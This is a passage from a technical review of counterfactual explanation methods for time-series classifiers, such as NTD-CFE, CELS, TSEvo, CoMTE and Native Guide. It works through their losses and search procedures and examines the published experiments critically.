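Both searches depend on scores to tell a promising failure from a hopeless one. With labels, all unsuccessful candidates tie.

### Reinforcement learning from labels alone

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, here a neural network that chooses edits, by rewarding edits that lead to the target class. Training needs a gradient only from the policy, so the classifier can be a forest or a list of rules, and its label is enough to compute the reward. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* trains its policy once on a whole dataset. CFWoT, which Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2024) present in *Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time-Series without Training Datasets*, trains separately for each input and so needs no dataset.

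Each action has three parts: a channel, a time step and an amount. The method adds the amount to every value of that channel from the chosen time step to the end of the series. In the worked example, raising only the second point by 1.5 would take two actions, one that adds 1.5 from the second point onwards and one that subtracts 1.5 from the third point onwards. After each action the method asks the classifier for its label and computes

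reward = 1 − 0.001 × L1(x, x′) if f(x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

Failures carry no distance penalty, because otherwise the policy would learn to stay close to the original and never flip the label. An episode starts from the original input and ends when the label flips or after 100 actions. The method then updates the policy's parameters θ for each action a taken at step t of the episode, when the series was xₜ:

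θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · G · ∇ ln π(a | xₜ)

Here π(a | xₜ) is the probability of the action under the policy, G is the total reward that followed, α is the learning rate, and γ = 0.99 reduces the weight of later rewards. Actions that came before a success become more likely. If an episode never reaches the target class, G is zero throughout, so the policy does not change until an episode succeeds by chance. This is the flat-label problem again, and Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the target label is not rare. By default the method runs 100 episodes, or at most 10,000 queries per input, and returns the closest counterfactual it has found.

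Users can also influence which channels change. Sun and colleagues show this with a dataset of national statistics and a hand-written rule for predicting high life expectancy. Among other conditions, the rule requires either GDP per capita or health expenditure to be above average for the last five years. For Albania, the method raised GDP. When they penalized changes to GDP ten times as heavily, the method raised health expenditure instead.

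Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2025) renamed the method NTD-CFE in *No D_train* and tested it on nine multichannel datasets with five classifiers each: a recurrent neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and two hand-written rules. They compared its success rate, the share of inputs for which it found a valid counterfactual, with CoMTE's. NTD-CFE's rate was the same in 27 of the 45 combinations, lower in 15 and higher in 3. In those three, the classifier assigned no training series to the target class, so CoMTE had nothing to copy. Where NTD-CFE and a baseline both succeeded on every input, NTD-CFE made fewer and smaller changes. On the gesture dataset NATOPS, with one of the rules as the classifier, it changed an average of 21 of 1,224 values, while CoMTE changed all of them.

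That margin probably reflects the baselines as much as NTD-CFE. CoMTE is supposed to swap as few channels as it can, yet it swapped all 24 on NATOPS for every classifier where it succeeded. Native Guide's average L1 distance exceeded a trillion in many of the tests, on data with a standard deviation of 1. Copying or averaging real series cannot produce distances that large, so something must have gone wrong in those runs. The rules also suit the method. All 18 test whether certain channels are high or low over the last stretch of the series, and an action that shifts a channel through to the end can change exactly that. The good results with the neural network are better evidence, because nobody designed that classifier around the action.

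NTD-CFE did less well on realism, which Sun and colleagues measured with the local outlier factor. It scored worse than CoMTE in 19 of 27 comparisons and equalled it in the other 8. For the neural network on NATOPS, only 29 percent of its counterfactuals passed the outlier check. Part of the reason may be that the method shifts a channel from one moment onwards, which creates a sudden step. The method can also reject candidates that the outlier detector flags, but the success rate in that case fell from 100 to 40 percent. This variant also loses the advantage of working without data, because the detector needs real series to compare against. Even the main version needed some data, since the experiments standardised every continuous channel, which requires its mean and spread.

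In the hardest cases, learning from labels takes many queries. With a random forest on Heartbeat, the search found a counterfactual for only 1 of 147 inputs within the default budget. Raising the limits to 1,000 episodes of 1,000 actions, or up to a million queries per input, increased the success rate to 77 percent, but only 4 percent of those counterfactuals passed the realism test. The input also appears to have been much smaller than the standard 61 channels of 405 points, because methods that rewrite the whole series changed only 610 values, or ten time points per channel.

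On PEMS-SF, a road traffic dataset with 963 channels, the reward may have been a problem. With the default penalty of 0.001, the reward for a counterfactual becomes negative once its L1 distance exceeds 1,000. The successful counterfactuals had average distances between about 1,500 and 3,700. If the experiments used the default penalty, the policy typically received a lower reward for finding a counterfactual than for failing to find one. The method found no counterfactuals for the random forest on that dataset.

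## Changing individual time points

### The Wachter loss

Most methods that adjust values one by one build on a loss that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, originally for tabular data:

L(x′) = λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's probability for the target class rather than its label, and y′ is the probability it should reach, normally 1. The first term is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability. The second is the distance from the original series. By default this is the L1 distance, with each time point scaled by its median absolute deviation, so a change adds less to the distance where the recorded series vary a lot. If more than half of the recorded series share one value at some time point, the deviation there is zero, and the software needs a substitute.

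The number λ sets how heavily the loss weighs the prediction against the distance from the original series. If λ is too small, leaving the series unchanged gives the lowest loss. The search therefore starts with a small λ and raises it until the label flips. In the implementation that Kan and colleagues tested, the search stops after 500 iterations if the label still hasn't flipped.

The four-point classifier from the previous section shows why a good λ is hard to choose. At x, the score is 0.047. With plain L1 distance, raising the second point by a small amount k lowers the squared error by 0.17k and adds k to the distance, so gradient descent stays at x until λ exceeds 5.8. With λ = 6, it raises the second point by 2.1, which gives a score of 0.77, although a rise of 1.5 is enough to reach the boundary. The squared error is flatter at x, where the prediction is confident, than near the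 boundary, so a λ large enough to move the search away from x also carries it too far past the boundary.

Only one value has changed in this solution, which is what an L1 penalty is meant to achieve, but this rarely happens on real series. In *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Höllig (2025) ran Wachter-style search on ten datasets, and it changed every value of every series.

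Part of the reason is the path the search takes. With λ = 6, while the score is between about 0.10 and 0.64, moving the first and third points also improves the objective, so the search moves them too and reverses these changes only later. If it stops as soon as the label flips, at 0.5, all three points stay changed. Step size also contributes, because the L1 penalty pulls each value back with the same force however small the remaining change. An optimiser with fixed steps therefore jumps back and forth across the original value instead of landing on it.

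In a long series, small changes to many points can also add up to a large change in z. Suppose that 150 points each have a slope of 0.2, meaning that a change of 1 at any of them raises z by 0.2. Changing every point by 0.1 then raises z by 3, the same increase required in the four-point example. Changing a single point would take a spike of 15. Both changes have an L1 norm of 15, but the L2 norm is 1.2 for the spread-out change and 15 for the spike. Security researchers call the spread-out change an adversarial perturbation, a change computed to alter a classifier's output while the input looks the same to a person. It suits an attacker but is useless as an explanation. The loss doesn't distinguish between these purposes because neither term depends on whether x′ resembles a real series.

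The resulting counterfactual often contains many invisible changes and a few visible ones. In one GunPoint example from Kan and colleagues, the visible changes form a zigzag on the falling edge of the hand movement, a shape that appears in none of the training series.

The method's performance depends on more than its formula. Höllig, using a ResNet classifier and 20 series per dataset, obtained valid counterfactuals for 40 percent of the GunPoint series and 30 percent of the Coffee series. Li, Bahri and colleagues (2024) reached 95 and 79 percent in *Info-CELS*, using another network and the Alibi implementation. Höllig's runs also changed the values of CBF by 0.86 on average, which is substantial for series with a standard deviation of about 1. Starting points, step sizes and stopping rules probably account for much of this.

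### Adding a pull towards real series

The obvious repair is to add the missing term. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* still follows gradients over the raw values, but minimises

L = (1/CT) Σ δ² + (1/CT) Σ δ + λ [ max(0, τ − p(x′)) + (1/k) Σ DTWγ(x′, Y) ]

The first two terms penalise the squared size and the absolute size of δ, the change from the original. The validity term becomes zero once p(x′), the probability of the target class, reaches the threshold τ. The last sum runs over the k series Y of the target class that are closest to the original input. The defaults are λ = 1 and k = 10.

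Ordinary DTW has no unique gradient when two alignments tie for the lowest cost. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum with

minγ(a₁, …, aₙ) = −γ log Σ exp(−aᵢ/γ)

For two alignments with costs 1 and 2, the soft minimum is 0.69 when γ = 1, and the lower-cost alignment contributes 73 percent of the gradient. When γ = 0.1, the soft minimum is almost exactly 1, the ordinary minimum. The experiments use γ = 1, so the gradient used to change the series combines contributions from many alignments.

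As printed, the terms have different scales. The two distance terms are averages over all values, while DTW sums the mismatches along the alignment. On CBF, with 128 time points, moving every value 0.1 away from the original makes the distance terms total 0.11. Being 0.1 away from a neighbour at every point makes the DTW term 1.28 if DTW matches the points one to one. Closeness to real series therefore counts for more than closeness to the original, and the imbalance grows with the length of the series.

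The three classes of CBF are a plateau (cylinder), a slow rise with a sudden drop (bell) and a sudden rise with a slow decline (funnel). The paper compares its method there with M-CELS and with Glacier, which also follows gradients but has no term for the target class's shape:

| Method on CBF | Validity | L1 | L2 | DTW to target-class neighbours | Share passing isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
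| Soft-DTW alignment | 1.000 | 9.87 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| Glacier | 0.360 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 0.987 |
| M-CELS | 0.226 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 2.40 | 0.984 |

The strong validity result also holds on the other datasets, with soft-DTW alignment never falling below 0.975 on any of the eight. The distances are harder to compare. L1 is averaged over all outputs, including those that failed to flip the label, so a search that barely changes the series and fails still gets a low L1. The method was almost certain to do well in the DTW column, which measures the distance to the ten nearest target-class series, because it minimises nearly the same quantity.

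The experiments also do not show how much the new soft-DTW term contributes. They included λ values of 1, 2 and 5 and k values of 5, 10 and 20, but no run without this term. Changing λ does not isolate the term's effect either, because λ also multiplies the validity term. The lowest λ gave the best realism, even though a higher λ puts more weight on realism.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Each alignment fills a table of T² cells, and each step needs one alignment per neighbour. That makes about 164,000 cells per step for CBF and about 14 million for Cricket, a gesture dataset whose series have 1,197 time points.

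### CELS and its mask

CELS, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, restricts where the values can go. It takes the nearest unlike neighbour n from the class with the second-highest probability and gives each time point a weight θₜ between 0 and 1:

x′ₜ = (1 − θₜ) xₜ + θₜ nₜ

A weight of 0 keeps the original value and a weight of 1 copies the neighbour's, so each value of x′ lies between two recorded values. The weights together form the mask. They start at random, and gradient descent adjusts them for up to 1,000 steps to minimise

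L(θ) = λ (1 − p(x′)) + (1/T) Σ θₜ + (1/T) Σ (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)²

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class, the second keeps the weights small, and the third penalises differences between adjacent weights. According to the journal version, *Info-CELS* (2025), smoother changes should produce more plausible series.

The experiments set λ to 1. Leaving the series unchanged then gives a loss of almost 1 if the classifier is confident, because of the first term, and copying the whole neighbour gives a loss of about 1, because of the second. A mask lowers the loss only if it raises the target probability by more than its average weight plus the smoothness penalty. If the classifier responds only to changes across most of the series, the loss may be lowest with no change at all. The Coffee dataset is an easier case. Li and colleagues found that λ = 0.3 was enough to flip every label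 there, which suggests that a small part of the spectrum determines the class.

After the last step, CELS rounds the mask, setting weights above a threshold to 1 and the others to 0. This makes the result sparse, because learned weights are seldom exactly 0. But the search optimised the blended series from before rounding. Rounding often undoes the label change, and the algorithm does not check for this. On seven UCR datasets, CELS flipped between 50 percent (BirdChicken) and 82 percent (ECG200) of the labels.

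In the four-point example, this would happen if the neighbour's second value were 4 instead of 2. A weight of 0.4 on that point alone would then give z = 0.2 and the target label, but rounding with a threshold of 0.5 sets the weight to 0, and the method returns the original series.

*Info-CELS* drops the rounding and returns the blend. It flipped the label for all 603 test inputs from the same seven datasets. The average target probability for each dataset rose from 0.40–0.68 to 0.81–0.97. Without rounding, more values change, so the counterfactuals are less sparse. The loss does not guarantee 100 percent validity, though Li and colleagues present it as a property of the method. On a dataset where flipping the label takes a mask over most of the series, the search could still return a blend that doesn't flip it.

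*M-CELS* extends CELS to several channels, with a separate weight for each channel at each time point. It averages the last two loss terms over the channels. The smoothness penalty applies only across time, so nothing in the loss encourages related channels to change together. The paper calls the method model-agnostic in the sense that it works with any deep learning model, which is consistent with its need for gradients.

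M-CELS also uses a softer threshold, which keeps weights above 0.5 at their learned value and sets the others to 0. This avoids sudden jumps to the neighbour's values, but it can only move the series back towards the original, whereas CELS also rounds some weights up. With the neighbour from the earlier example, (0, 2, 0, 1), the weights (0, 0.7, 0.4, 0) give z = 0.2 and the target label. CELS rounds them to (0, 1, 0, 0), which raises z to 1. M-CELS keeps (0, 0.7, 0, 0), which lowers z to −0.2 and restores the original label.

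This may be one reason why the reported results differ so much. On seven multichannel datasets, *M-CELS* reports a higher average target probability for its method than for Alibi, AB-CF, and a blending version of Native Guide. The soft-DTW paper tested the M-CELS method on two of those datasets, with the recommended settings but a different network. The method flipped only 19 percent of the labels on Cricket and 27 percent on Epilepsy.

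### TSEvo, a search without gradients

TSEvo needs only class probabilities. It scores each candidate on three objectives and tries to make all of them small:

O₁ = (1/CT) Σ δ  O₂ = share of values with δ ≠ 0  O₃ = 1 − p(x′)

The search scores each candidate on proximity, sparsity and distance from the target class. It keeps the three scores separate, so there is no λ to tune. It uses non-dominated sorting, which prefers a candidate if no other is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one.

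In TSEvo, which Höllig and colleagues developed, all candidates start as copies of the input. Each has its own window length, drawn at random from 1 up to half the length of the series, and the search cuts the candidate into windows of that length. Crossover swaps windows between two candidates at the same positions. Mutation brings in new values and can do so in three ways.

Opposing information mutation copies a window from a randomly chosen series of another class. Frequency mutation uses a Fourier transform to split the series into waves of different frequencies, replaces one frequency band with the same band from a series chosen the same way, and transforms the result back. Gaussian mutation replaces a single value with a random draw, using the mean and standard deviation of the other-class series at that time point. Because it ignores the values on either side, it can easily create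 a spike.

The choice of mutation affects sparsity most. On CBF, opposing information changed 26 percent of the values and Gaussian mutation 62 percent. Frequency mutation changed 88 percent because every wave runs through the whole series. For the main comparison, Höllig used a combined version in which each candidate has its own mutation type, so types that work well spread through the population. The version in tscf-eval uses only opposing information by default, with windows of 5, 10 or 20 points, so its results may differ from Höllig's.

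TSEvo achieved full validity without gradients in these tests, flipping every label on all ten datasets, while Wachter-style search flipped between 0 and 85 percent. TSEvo changed between 11 and 85 percent of the values, while Wachter-style search changed all of them, and TSEvo's average change was smaller on every dataset except GunPoint. The comparison overstates TSEvo's advantage, though, because the Wachter baseline was weak. The same loss did much better in the tests by Li and colleagues.

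TSEvo's search is inefficient mainly because each query tests one random combination of edits, while each backward pass in CELS shows how every value affects the score. A full CELS run of 1,000 forward and backward passes needs roughly as much computation as a few thousand queries, not far from the 5,000 or so in a default TSEvo run in tscf-eval. Kan and colleagues report that TSEvo ran out of time on EigenWorms, whose series contain more than 100,000 values.

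TSEvo also cannot directly identify which values in a copied window matter. If only three of 20 copied values affect the label, further random edits have to remove the other 17. In a GunPoint example from Kan and colleagues, the counterfactual has a small bump on the falling edge and an abrupt jump around time step 110. An actor is unlikely to jerk a hand away and bring it straight back. Kan and colleagues also found that changes too small to see sometimes affected the predictions for TSEvo's counterfactuals, which they had not expected of an evolutionary method.

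### Realism with free values and with values tied to a neighbour

The output of a failed search can pass the usual tests of realism, because an unchanged input is a real series and an outlier detector is unlikely to flag it. On GunPoint, Glacier flipped no labels, yet all of its outputs passed the isolation forest.

Höllig's measure has a different weakness. It checks whether the five recorded series nearest to an output have the same predicted class, but not how near they are. On ECG5000, Wachter-style search produced no valid counterfactual and moved the values by 12.4 on average, in data with a standard deviation of about 1. Its outputs still scored 0.989, above TSEvo's 0.971. The text also says that higher scores are better, while the printed formula implies that lower ones are. The scores are therefore weak evidence on whether free values produce unrealistic series, and the plotted examples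 are better evidence.

A fairer comparison needs two methods that both flip most labels. Soft-DTW alignment and M-CELS do so on TwoLeadECG and Coffee:

| Dataset | Method | Validity | L1 | Share passing isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoLeadECG | Soft-DTW alignment | 1.000 | 1.45 | 1.000 |
| TwoLeadECG | M-CELS | 0.970 | 0.25 | 0.879 |
| Coffee | Soft-DTW alignment | 1.000 | 5.98 | 1.000 |
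| Coffee | M-CELS | 1.000 | 0.53 | 0.636 |

On Coffee, the isolation forest flagged more than a third of the M-CELS counterfactuals as outliers, even though each of their values lies between two recorded ones, so tying single values to a neighbour is evidently not enough to prevent outliers. The mask can switch between the two recorded curves from one time point to the next. Where the curves are far apart, this creates a jump that neither contains. Soft-DTW alignment discourages such jumps by comparing the whole sequence with real ones, but it needed 6 to 11 times as much total change. In the soft-DTW paper's results on CBF, the outputs of M-CELS look as much like adversarial perturbations as those of Glacier, which doesn't copy from a neighbour.

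CELS and Info-CELS offer the cleanest comparison because they use the same neighbour and loss and differ only in the rounding. Li and colleagues applied three outlier detectors to the counterfactuals for seven datasets. Without rounding, the share of outliers fell in 15 of the 21 comparisons and stayed the same in the other six. The share flagged by the one-class support vector machine fell from 75 to 38 percent on CBF and from 35 to 2 percent on Plane. Smooth transitions between the two curves therefore seem to reduce outliers, but they don't always do so. On BirdChicken, the isolation forest flagged half of the counterfactuals from each method.

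When a class contains more than one typical shape, aligning with several neighbours may produce a shape that represents none of them well, as the soft-DTW paper acknowledges. Earthquakes, with its isolated peaks, could be such a case. On that dataset, 92 percent of the soft-DTW counterfactuals passed the isolation forest, compared with all of the M-CELS outputs. The M-CELS outputs were also closer to the target class under DTW, at 0.29 against 0.78, although the paper reports that its method had the best DTW score on every dataset. However, M-CELS flipped only 17 percent of the labels, so most of its realistic outputs were not counterfactuals.

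## Replacing whole channels

CoMTE (Ates et al.) copies whole channels from another recording, so it cannot create the jumps within a channel that CELS and M-CELS can cause by switching between two recorded curves. The channels in the counterfactual can still be mismatched with each other, because they come from two separate recordings.

### The search for channels to swap

CoMTE first picks a series to copy from, called the distractor. The candidates are the training series that belong to the target class and that the classifier labels correctly. CoMTE tries several of those closest to the input in Euclidean distance and keeps the best result. The version in tscf-eval accepts any reference series that the classifier puts in the target class, even if its true label is different.

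For each channel j, the method either keeps the input's channel xⱼ (aⱼ = 0) or replaces it with the distractor's channel dⱼ (aⱼ = 1):

x′ⱼ = (1 − aⱼ) xⱼ + aⱼ dⱼ

If n is the number of swapped channels and p(x′) is the probability of the target class, the loss is

L = max(0, 0.95 − p(x′))² + λ · max(0, n − 3)

The first term becomes zero once the probability reaches 0.95. Ates and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment, because raising the probability to 1 was usually infeasible and barely changed the explanations. The second term is zero for up to three channels, a number they took from a survey of research on how people explain things. The loss therefore treats a one-channel answer and a three-channel answer as equally good.

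The first term can never exceed 0.95², or about 0.90, so λ has to be fairly small. With tscf-eval's default of 0.8, a four-channel set that reaches the threshold has a loss of 0.80. A three-channel set with a target probability of only 0.06 has a lower loss, 0.79, even though it fails to flip the label. tscf-eval reduces this problem by choosing channels according to their target probability and using the loss only to compare distractors.

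One of CoMTE's two search methods is greedy. In each round, it swaps in the best remaining channel from a distractor, until the target probability reaches 0.95. With 20 channels there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, but a greedy pass takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 evaluations per distractor, or 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 if three swaps are enough.

The other search is hill climbing, which Ates and colleagues added for data with many channels. It starts from a random set of channels and makes one random change at a time. In the conference version, *Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2021), each change adds or removes one channel. The search keeps the change unless the loss gets worse, and it restarts from new random sets because it can get stuck. Each step takes one evaluation, regardless of the number of channels.

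Random search isn't always faster than greedy search. If a series has 839 channels and the random starting set contains half of them, reducing that set to three channels through random proposals takes roughly 4,000 evaluations, while greedy search takes 2,514 to make three swaps.

After hill climbing, CoMTE removes any swapped channel that has no effect on the target probability. It falls back on greedy search only if no swapped channels are left. CoMTE can therefore return an invalid counterfactual when the remaining swaps raise the target probability without flipping the label. A valid counterfactual always exists, since swapping every channel turns the input into the distractor. *UniCoMTE*, a later version from the same group, uses greedy search whenever hill climbing fails to produce a valid counterfactual.

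Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues tested CoMTE on seven datasets in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*. CoMTE's average validity was 93 percent for one neural network and 91 percent for another. The gap in the original fallback may be one reason it fell short of 100 percent. On the gesture dataset NATOPS, CoMTE changed 28 percent of the values, equivalent to six or seven of the 24 channels. This is well above the preferred three but far below the 24 that Sun and colleagues reported for the same dataset. Implementation errors could plausibly explain such differences, since Paredes Cetina and colleagues mention fixing a bug in the CoMTE code of TSInterpret, the software library they used.

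### Why finding the smallest set is hard

Ates and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of channels is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. They adapt a proof by Karlsson and colleagues that starts from the hitting set problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The hitting set problem is to find the fewest elements such that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them.

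The proof turns any hitting set problem into a channel-swapping problem. Each element becomes a channel with a single time point, and each set becomes a tree in a random forest. A tree votes for the target class if any channel in its set has the value 1. The input is all zeros and the distractor is all ones, so swapping a channel changes its value from 0 to 1. All the trees vote for the target class exactly when the swapped channels include at least one from every set, so a fast method for finding the fewest swaps would also solve hitting set quickly. The general problem, with longer series and a choice of distractors, is at least as hard.

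A small forest of this kind also shows how the greedy search can swap more channels than necessary. Of six trees that use channels a, b and c, two check a and c, two check b and c, one checks only a, and one checks only b. Swapping c wins four votes, while swapping a or b wins three, so the search starts with c. It must then swap both a and b to win the last two votes, although swapping a and b alone would have won all six. Removing channels that have no effect would correct this, but the paper describes that step only for hill climbing.

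For the hitting set problem, a greedy algorithm finds a set at most a logarithmic factor larger than the smallest one. This guarantee does not extend to classifiers in which swapping one channel can cancel the effect of swapping another, and Ates and colleagues list a bound for their method as an open problem.

### The original experiments

Three of the four datasets contain supercomputer telemetry, such as counters of memory use and network traffic on each compute node. The fourth, NATOPS, records the positions of a person's hands, wrists, thumbs and elbows.

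| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Samples | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPAS | type of performance anomaly | 617 | 839 |
| Cori | which of 6 applications is running | 9,216 | 819 |
| Taxonomist | which of 11 applications is running | 4,728 | 563 |
| NATOPS | which of 6 gestures the person makes | 360 | 24 |

Ates and colleagues explained three kinds of classifier. A random forest and a logistic regression used 11 summary statistics of each channel, such as its mean, maximum and percentiles. An autoencoder trained on healthy runs flagged any series it reconstructed poorly. They compared their method with SHAP, a random choice of channels, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around the input.

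In the main example, the random forest correctly detects a memory leak in a 45-second window. CoMTE replaces two channels to change the prediction to "healthy". One counts memory page allocations, which are frequent and periodic in the leaking run. The other counts successful allocations of huge pages, which are large blocks of memory. A leak can occur without successful huge page allocations, and these allocations would fail on a machine with fragmented memory. Ates and colleagues conclude that their training data over-represents machines with little fragmentation, probably because all their benchmark runs were short.

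For the same input, SHAP returned 187 features with very similar scores, and LIME returned ten, its default number. CoMTE's explanations usually had fewer than three channels, though difficult cases needed up to ten. The comparison somewhat favours CoMTE because only CoMTE searches for a small sufficient set.

To test whether the explanations match what the model uses, Ates and colleagues trained logistic regressions that relied on only five to nine channels. CoMTE swapped only channels that the model used. SHAP's explanations also contained only used channels, while LIME's included some irrelevant ones on Cori and Taxonomist. CoMTE could hardly have failed this test, because swapping an ignored channel never raises the target probability. It found only a minority of the channels that the model used, which is also unsurprising because its search stops once the probability is high enough.

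Another test measured how much the set of swapped channels changes between similar inputs, relative to the distance between those inputs. CoMTE was the most stable method. On NATOPS, the greedy search was more stable than hill climbing, probably because it checks every channel before choosing one.

The last test measured how often a swap that corrects one misclassified window also corrects others with the same error. Across six kinds of error on HPAS, Ates and colleagues report an average success rate of over 40 percent. The rate was 100 percent when the classifier had mistaken heavy processor use for a cache problem. The other five kinds ranged from 13 to 48 percent and averaged 32, so an administrator would still have to look at most errors individually.

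None of these tests measured realism. Ates and colleagues argue that copying channels from a recorded run guarantees realism, and they are right about each channel on its own.

### What a whole channel can explain

A system administrator can look up a named channel such as "page allocations" much more easily than interpret a change at time step 82. CoMTE also plots the original and replacement curves together, so the user sees what a healthy value looks like. All the replacements come from a single distractor, so the administrator can open that run's logs as well. However, the names are less helpful than they seem because, as Ates and colleagues point out, counters with the same name can mean different things on different processors.

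The drawback is that a swap changes the channel over the whole time span. If a two-second burst in a 45-second series caused the prediction, CoMTE still replaces all 45 seconds of the channel, and the user has to guess which part mattered. *TriShGAN* (2025) criticises methods that change whole signals for often altering regions that did not need to change. *M-CELS* makes the stronger claim that CoMTE modifies the entire series, which is true only when CoMTE swaps every channel.

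Replacing a whole channel does not show which time points mattered, but this did little harm in the original experiments. The random forest and the logistic regression used only summary statistics that stay the same when the time points are shuffled. Their predictions therefore could not depend on when something happened, and an explanation that pointed to a particular moment would have been misleading. The loss of timing is more serious for a convolutional network, which can respond to a short pattern.

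### Channels that do not belong together

Suppose a compute node has 128 GB of memory, with 120 GB in use and 8 GB free. In the distractor, 40 GB is in use and 88 GB is free. If CoMTE swaps only the channel for free memory, the counterfactual describes a node with 120 GB in use and 88 GB free, or 208 GB in total. Both curves are real recordings, but no 128 GB node could produce them together. A logistic regression cannot detect this inconsistency because it only adds up the contributions of the channels.

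Swapping fewer channels does not necessarily make the result more realistic, because any mixture of the input and the distractor is new, even though both are real recordings. CoMTE takes all its replacement channels from a single distractor, which limits the mixture to two sources. *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (2022) describes CoMTE as finding a separate neighbour for each variable, which would allow many more sources, but the original algorithm does not work that way.

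In one example, an autoencoder had labelled a run with a network anomaly as healthy, and CoMTE had to swap six related network counters to change the label. Ates and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder had learned that these counters move together. This is doubtful, because an autoencoder that had learned this should have reconstructed the series badly when only one counter was out of step. It treats badly reconstructed series as anomalous, so a single swap would have pushed the prediction towards "anomalous". A simpler explanation is that the autoencoder averages its error over all channels, and it took six swaps to raise the average above the threshold.

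Electrocardiograms (ECGs) provide better evidence of the problem because their channels, called leads, all record the same heart. Lead II is by definition the sum of leads I and III, so replacing one of the three with another patient's recording breaks that equality. *UniCoMTE* replaces segments of individual leads and needs an average of 2.93 segments to change an ECG's classification from abnormal to normal. The shorter edits help with timing, but the replacement segments still come from another patient.

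Seven clinicians who specialise in cardiology gave its explanations an average rating of 3.69 out of 5. They did not rate any other method, so the score does not show whether these explanations are better than a heatmap. One of the paper's co-authors is also among the clinicians thanked for taking part. In one failure, replacement pieces meant to remove the signs of left bundle branch block, a conduction fault, disrupted the timing between the heart's upper and lower chambers and introduced signs of a different fault. In two others, the classifier accepted a counterfactual as normal although the heart rate was still about 50 beats per minute. Some replacements also copied flat lines caused by faulty electrodes in the source recordings, even though the researchers had already removed 821 nearly flat recordings.

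Later papers recognise the dependence between channels more often than they account for it. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), on predicting machine failures, stresses that sensors on a machine are physically coupled and that a proposed change must match an action an operator could take. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026), a counterfactual method for forecasting, uses Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one variable help to predict another. These tests can show that one sensor follows another, but they are not designed to enforce a constraint at a single moment, such as the memory total.

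Changing linked channels together is a more direct remedy. In an ECG, this would mean replacing all 12 leads over the same interval, which changes more values but keeps the leads consistent. Some of the clinicians in the *UniCoMTE* study wanted more pieces replaced to make the waveform clearer. SETS, which replaces shapelets, also tries combinations of channels when changing one is not enough, but it does so to flip the label rather than to keep the channels consistent.

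In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can generate new series, and use its decoder to produce all the channels at once instead of copying them. They report 18.7 percent higher plausibility than earlier methods on radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters.

A series with a single channel can't have mismatched channels, but it also gives CoMTE no choice of which channels to replace, so a simple search for the nearest unlike neighbour would give much the same result. Having two channels helps little. On Libras, which records the horizontal and vertical position of a hand, Paredes Cetina and colleagues found that CoMTE left only a quarter of the values unchanged. On average, it replaced 1.5 of the two channels.

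## Replacing segments with pieces of real series

Copying only part of a channel preserves the timing information that CoMTE loses, and also works on single-channel series. Delaney and colleagues built Native Guide on this idea. Their first version, from September 2020, could only blend two series. The version they published in 2021 also copies a window from the nearest unlike neighbour into the input.

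### How Native Guide grows a window

Native Guide starts with the short window with the highest importance scores and replaces its values with the neighbour's at the same time steps. If the predicted label stays the same, it lengthens the window and tries again.

Copying longer and longer windows from the neighbour always produces a counterfactual if the classifier puts the neighbour in the target class, because the longest window covers the whole series and turns the input into the neighbour. If the window grows by one point at a time, a series of T points needs at most T queries. The search can fail only if the method picked the neighbour by its recorded label and the classifier predicts a different class for it.

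In the four-point example, the input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the neighbour is (0, 2, 0, 1). Copying only the second value gives (0, 2, 1, 0), with z = 1 and the target label. If the importance scores had wrongly been highest at the fourth point, copying the last value or the last two would not flip the label. Copying the last three would, but the result is identical to the neighbour. Poor importance scores therefore still lead to a valid counterfactual, but a less sparse one.

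Even good scores don't guarantee a short window, because the time points that contribute most to a class are not necessarily those where the input and its neighbour differ. Native Guide also tests only one window of each length. Testing every possible window of a GunPoint series would take 11,325 queries instead of at most 150.

### The blending version

The older version moves the whole input towards the neighbour. A plain average works badly when the two series have the same peak at different times, because it produces two lower peaks. Barycentre averaging under DTW avoids this problem. It starts from a draft average, aligns the draft with both series, and replaces each of the draft's values with the weighted mean of all the values matched to it. After a few repetitions, the two peaks usually merge into one of nearly full height.

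The tscf-eval implementation increases the neighbour's weight β until the target class has a probability of at least 0.5. Blending creates no edges between copied and original values.

The rising weight may explain some extremely large distances in published comparisons. *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* used the blending version as a baseline. The baseline's median L1 distance was 837, but its mean was 1.42 trillion because of 11 extreme cases among 1,221 counterfactuals. The paper attributes these cases to Native Guide raising the weight until it finds a counterfactual. But at β = 1 the blend is already the neighbour, so the weight probably went past 1 in these cases.

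The input's weight, 1 − β, is then negative. With β = 1.5, it is −0.5. If DTW matches a point in the average to one value of the neighbour and three of the input, the total weight is 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0. The algorithm divides by this total, which rounding errors can leave at about 10⁻¹⁴, so the result is enormous. The trillion-sized distances that Sun and colleagues reported for Native Guide could have the same cause. Stopping at β = 1 would prevent this, but the method would then sometimes find no counterfactual.

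### What the original experiments show

Delaney and colleagues tested the window version on five UCR datasets with a convolutional network. They compared it with the unedited neighbour and with Wachter-style search using Nelder–Mead.

The first experiment measured proximity to the input. Counterfactuals from Native Guide and Wachter-style search were both significantly closer than the neighbour in L1 and L2 distance (p < 0.01). Native Guide's counterfactuals can't be farther away than the neighbour, because at each time step they either copy the neighbour's value or keep the input's.

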